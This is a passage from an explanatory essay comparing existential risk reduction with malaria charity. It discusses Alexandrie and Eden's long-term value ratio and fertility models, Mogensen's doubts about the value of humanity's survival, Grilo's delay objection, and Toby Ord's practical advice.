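### What if other causes have lasting effects?

So far, the comparison with malaria has unfairly counted every later century that people would enjoy if humanity survived, while ignoring any effect that saving a child has on later generations. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) examine this difference. They grant that good lives count equally whenever people live them, and that most lives will probably be in the far future, but they ask whether extinction is the only disaster that permanently reduces the number of people.

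Parfit thought that humanity would eventually rebuild after a war that killed 99% of people. Alexandrie and Eden call this assumption *recovery*. If the population recovers within a few centuries, a disaster that kills half of humanity prevents only a tiny share of all future lives. If it never recovers, the disaster halves the population in every later century.

They compare disasters by their *long-term value ratio*. This is the percentage of all present and future lives that a disaster would destroy, divided by the percentage of present lives. Extinction destroys 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. A disaster that kills half of the people now alive but destroys only 1% of all lives has a ratio of 0.02. If the population never recovered, the ratio would be 1, the same as for extinction. (In an online summary of the work, Alexandrie has this backwards and says that the ratio is above 1 if the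 population recovers.)

The ratio measures cost-effectiveness only if governments have already divided their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each disaster saves the same number of present lives. In that case, a donor who also cares about future people should spend where the ratio is highest.

If natural resources limit the population, as Thomas Malthus thought in 1798, it would recover after a disaster, because the survivors would have more land each and could raise more children. If social norms fix the size of families instead, the survivors would have no more children than they would have had anyway, and the population would never catch up.

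The Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, can give a worse result than either. Suppose a pandemic kills many workers but leaves factories and farms intact. Wages rise, so parents can afford more children, but they also lose more income when they take time off to raise them. If the lost income matters more to them, the birth rate falls and the population shrinks further. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, this happens when a disaster kills more than about 13% of people, and the ratio peaks at just under 2.4 when about 35% die.

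More generally, the population doesn't recover if a disaster destroys people and capital in the same proportion. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all factories, houses and machines. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before and earns the same wage, so they have no economic reason to change how many children they have. The population stays at half of what it would have been, and the war has a ratio of 1.

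Only Malthus's model clearly implies recovery. But in that model, people can also increase the population permanently by increasing the supply of natural resources, for example by preventing the loss of farmland, so this work would again compete with preventing extinction.

Alexandrie and Eden also describe a way to increase the population permanently. Bed nets save a life for about $5,000. If donors also provided $40,000 of new capital, capital per person would stay the same, and the world's population would be permanently larger by one part in eight billion. Assuming 10²⁴ future lives, they calculate that $100 spent this way would add 275 billion lives, over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity. They do not claim that this is one of the best uses of money, and they warn that the calculation requires their model of fertility to hold indefinitely.

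Under the constant-risk model, rather than a fixed 10²⁴ lives, the result depends heavily on the extinction risk. An increase of one part in eight billion adds 1.25 lives to a century that would otherwise have 10 billion. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity lasts five centuries on average, so $45,000 adds about six lives at $7,200 each. If the risk is 0.1%, humanity lasts a thousand centuries on average, and the same money adds 1,250 lives at $36 each. The illustrative existential risk project costs $100 per life in both cases, so it is cheaper than this scheme at 20% risk but more expensive at 0.1%.

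Ord's reply to the sceptic is limited because a low constant risk leaves the value of a temporary reduction unchanged but makes other work with permanent benefits more valuable. If the risk is 20%, making every later century 1% better is worth 0.04v, less than half as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk is 0.1%, the same improvement is worth about 10v, ten times as much as removing all of this century's risk. Thorstad cites Philip Trammell for the similar idea that people should spend money on preventing extinction if the risk is high but invest it for future generations if the risk is low.

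One objection is that few benefits last for a thousand centuries. If the extinction risk were 0.1% and a tenth of the extra population disappeared every century, the bed nets and capital would add only about 12 lives, at $3,600 each. Economists built these fertility models to explain a few generations of behaviour. Alexandrie and Eden also accept that natural resources might one day limit the population again, perhaps because people who want large families pass on that preference. But for now, fertility is below replacement in most high- and middle-income countries.

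Another problem is that projects to prevent extinction also prevent smaller disasters, and vice versa. Better vaccines and faster testing, for example, help against both mild pandemics and those that could kill everyone. The two kinds of project therefore probably differ less than the ratios suggest.

The assumption about governments is also doubtful. If governments neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, the next dollar spent on preventing it will achieve more than the ratio implies. Alexandrie and Eden give good reasons to doubt that preventing extinction is far better than every other cause, but they have not found one that is clearly better.

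### Is a century worth 10 billion lives?

These prices all assume that a century of human existence is worth as much as 10 billion good lives. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that even people who are sure survival is good may need to know how good it is before weighing it against other priorities. He notes that Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and that Ord likewise describes only what humanity could achieve.

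Some philosophers are much more pessimistic. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, and no conscious life at all. Others are mainly concerned about animals. Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals and will probably torment more. Most of these animals would not die out with humanity. Mogensen observes that even an engineered virus that killed every human would be unlikely to threaten distantly related species. To include animals, v has to measure how much better or worse humans make a century for people and animals together.

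If harm to animals cancelled out nine tenths of the good in human lives, v, the value of a century, would be a billion lives, and the existential risk project would have to remove 0.033% of the risk to match malaria medicine. Someone might instead think there is a 70% chance that a century is worth 10 billion lives and a 30% chance that it is equally bad. The expected value of v would then be 4 billion lives, and the project would have to remove 0.0083% of the risk. If the expected value is negative, preventing extinction does harm, and in the constant-risk model it does the same amount of harm whether the risk is high or low.

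These doubts apply to malaria medicine as well, since a child who survives will also affect animals. They support causes that improve lives, including animals' lives, more than causes that add human life.

Grilo (2024) suggests in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* that work to prevent extinction mostly makes slightly better worlds more likely, not worlds with an astronomically valuable future. In the constant-risk model, humanity survives for an average of 1/r more centuries after a project saves it. If the project only delays the disaster by ten years, it is worth f·r × 0.1v, which is much less than f·v. At a risk of 20% it is worth 0.02f·v, and at 0.1% it is worth 0.0001f·v.

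Mogensen discusses a similar puzzle about a young person who steps in front of a bus and dies. If the crash had not killed her immediately, she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later. But it would be odd to conclude that the crash shortened her life by only a few weeks, because without it she would probably have lived for decades. Whether Grilo's doubt applies to extinction therefore depends on whether a project removes the whole danger, as deflecting an asteroid does, or only delays it, as a ceasefire may.

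### Ord's practical advice

In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that reducing existential risk should be a major global priority, which is a much weaker claim than the astronomical value thesis. He adds that someone more sceptical, who put the risk at one in 100, might not act very differently, since "an existential risk of either probability would be a key global priority". In the constant-risk model, cutting the risk by a given fraction has the same value at either probability, which supports his point. But the world can have several priorities, and a donor still has to decide where the next dollar would do the most good.

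Ord's advice in the interview depended on what people already do. He suggested that biologists consider working on engineered pandemics and that climate scientists study the most extreme warming. Officials in a finance ministry could try to lower the discount rates in its handbooks. Others could donate, since organisations in the field are sometimes short of money.

He made few policy recommendations because he thought it was easy to propose policies that do harm. Some of the ones he made might be cheap. For example, he wanted every company that sells custom DNA to check its orders for dangerous pathogens, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous diseases to be more open about accidents. With v at 10 billion lives, a rule that cost $10 million would have to remove only one part in three million of this century's risk to be as cost-effective as malaria medicine.

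Ord worked on global poverty before he turned to extinction risk, and he founded Giving What We Can, whose members had pledged over $1 billion to effective charities by 2020. He thought advocates were wrong to try to sound contrarian, for example by telling people who cared about saving lives that something else was more important. He was talking about how to persuade people, not how they should divide their money.
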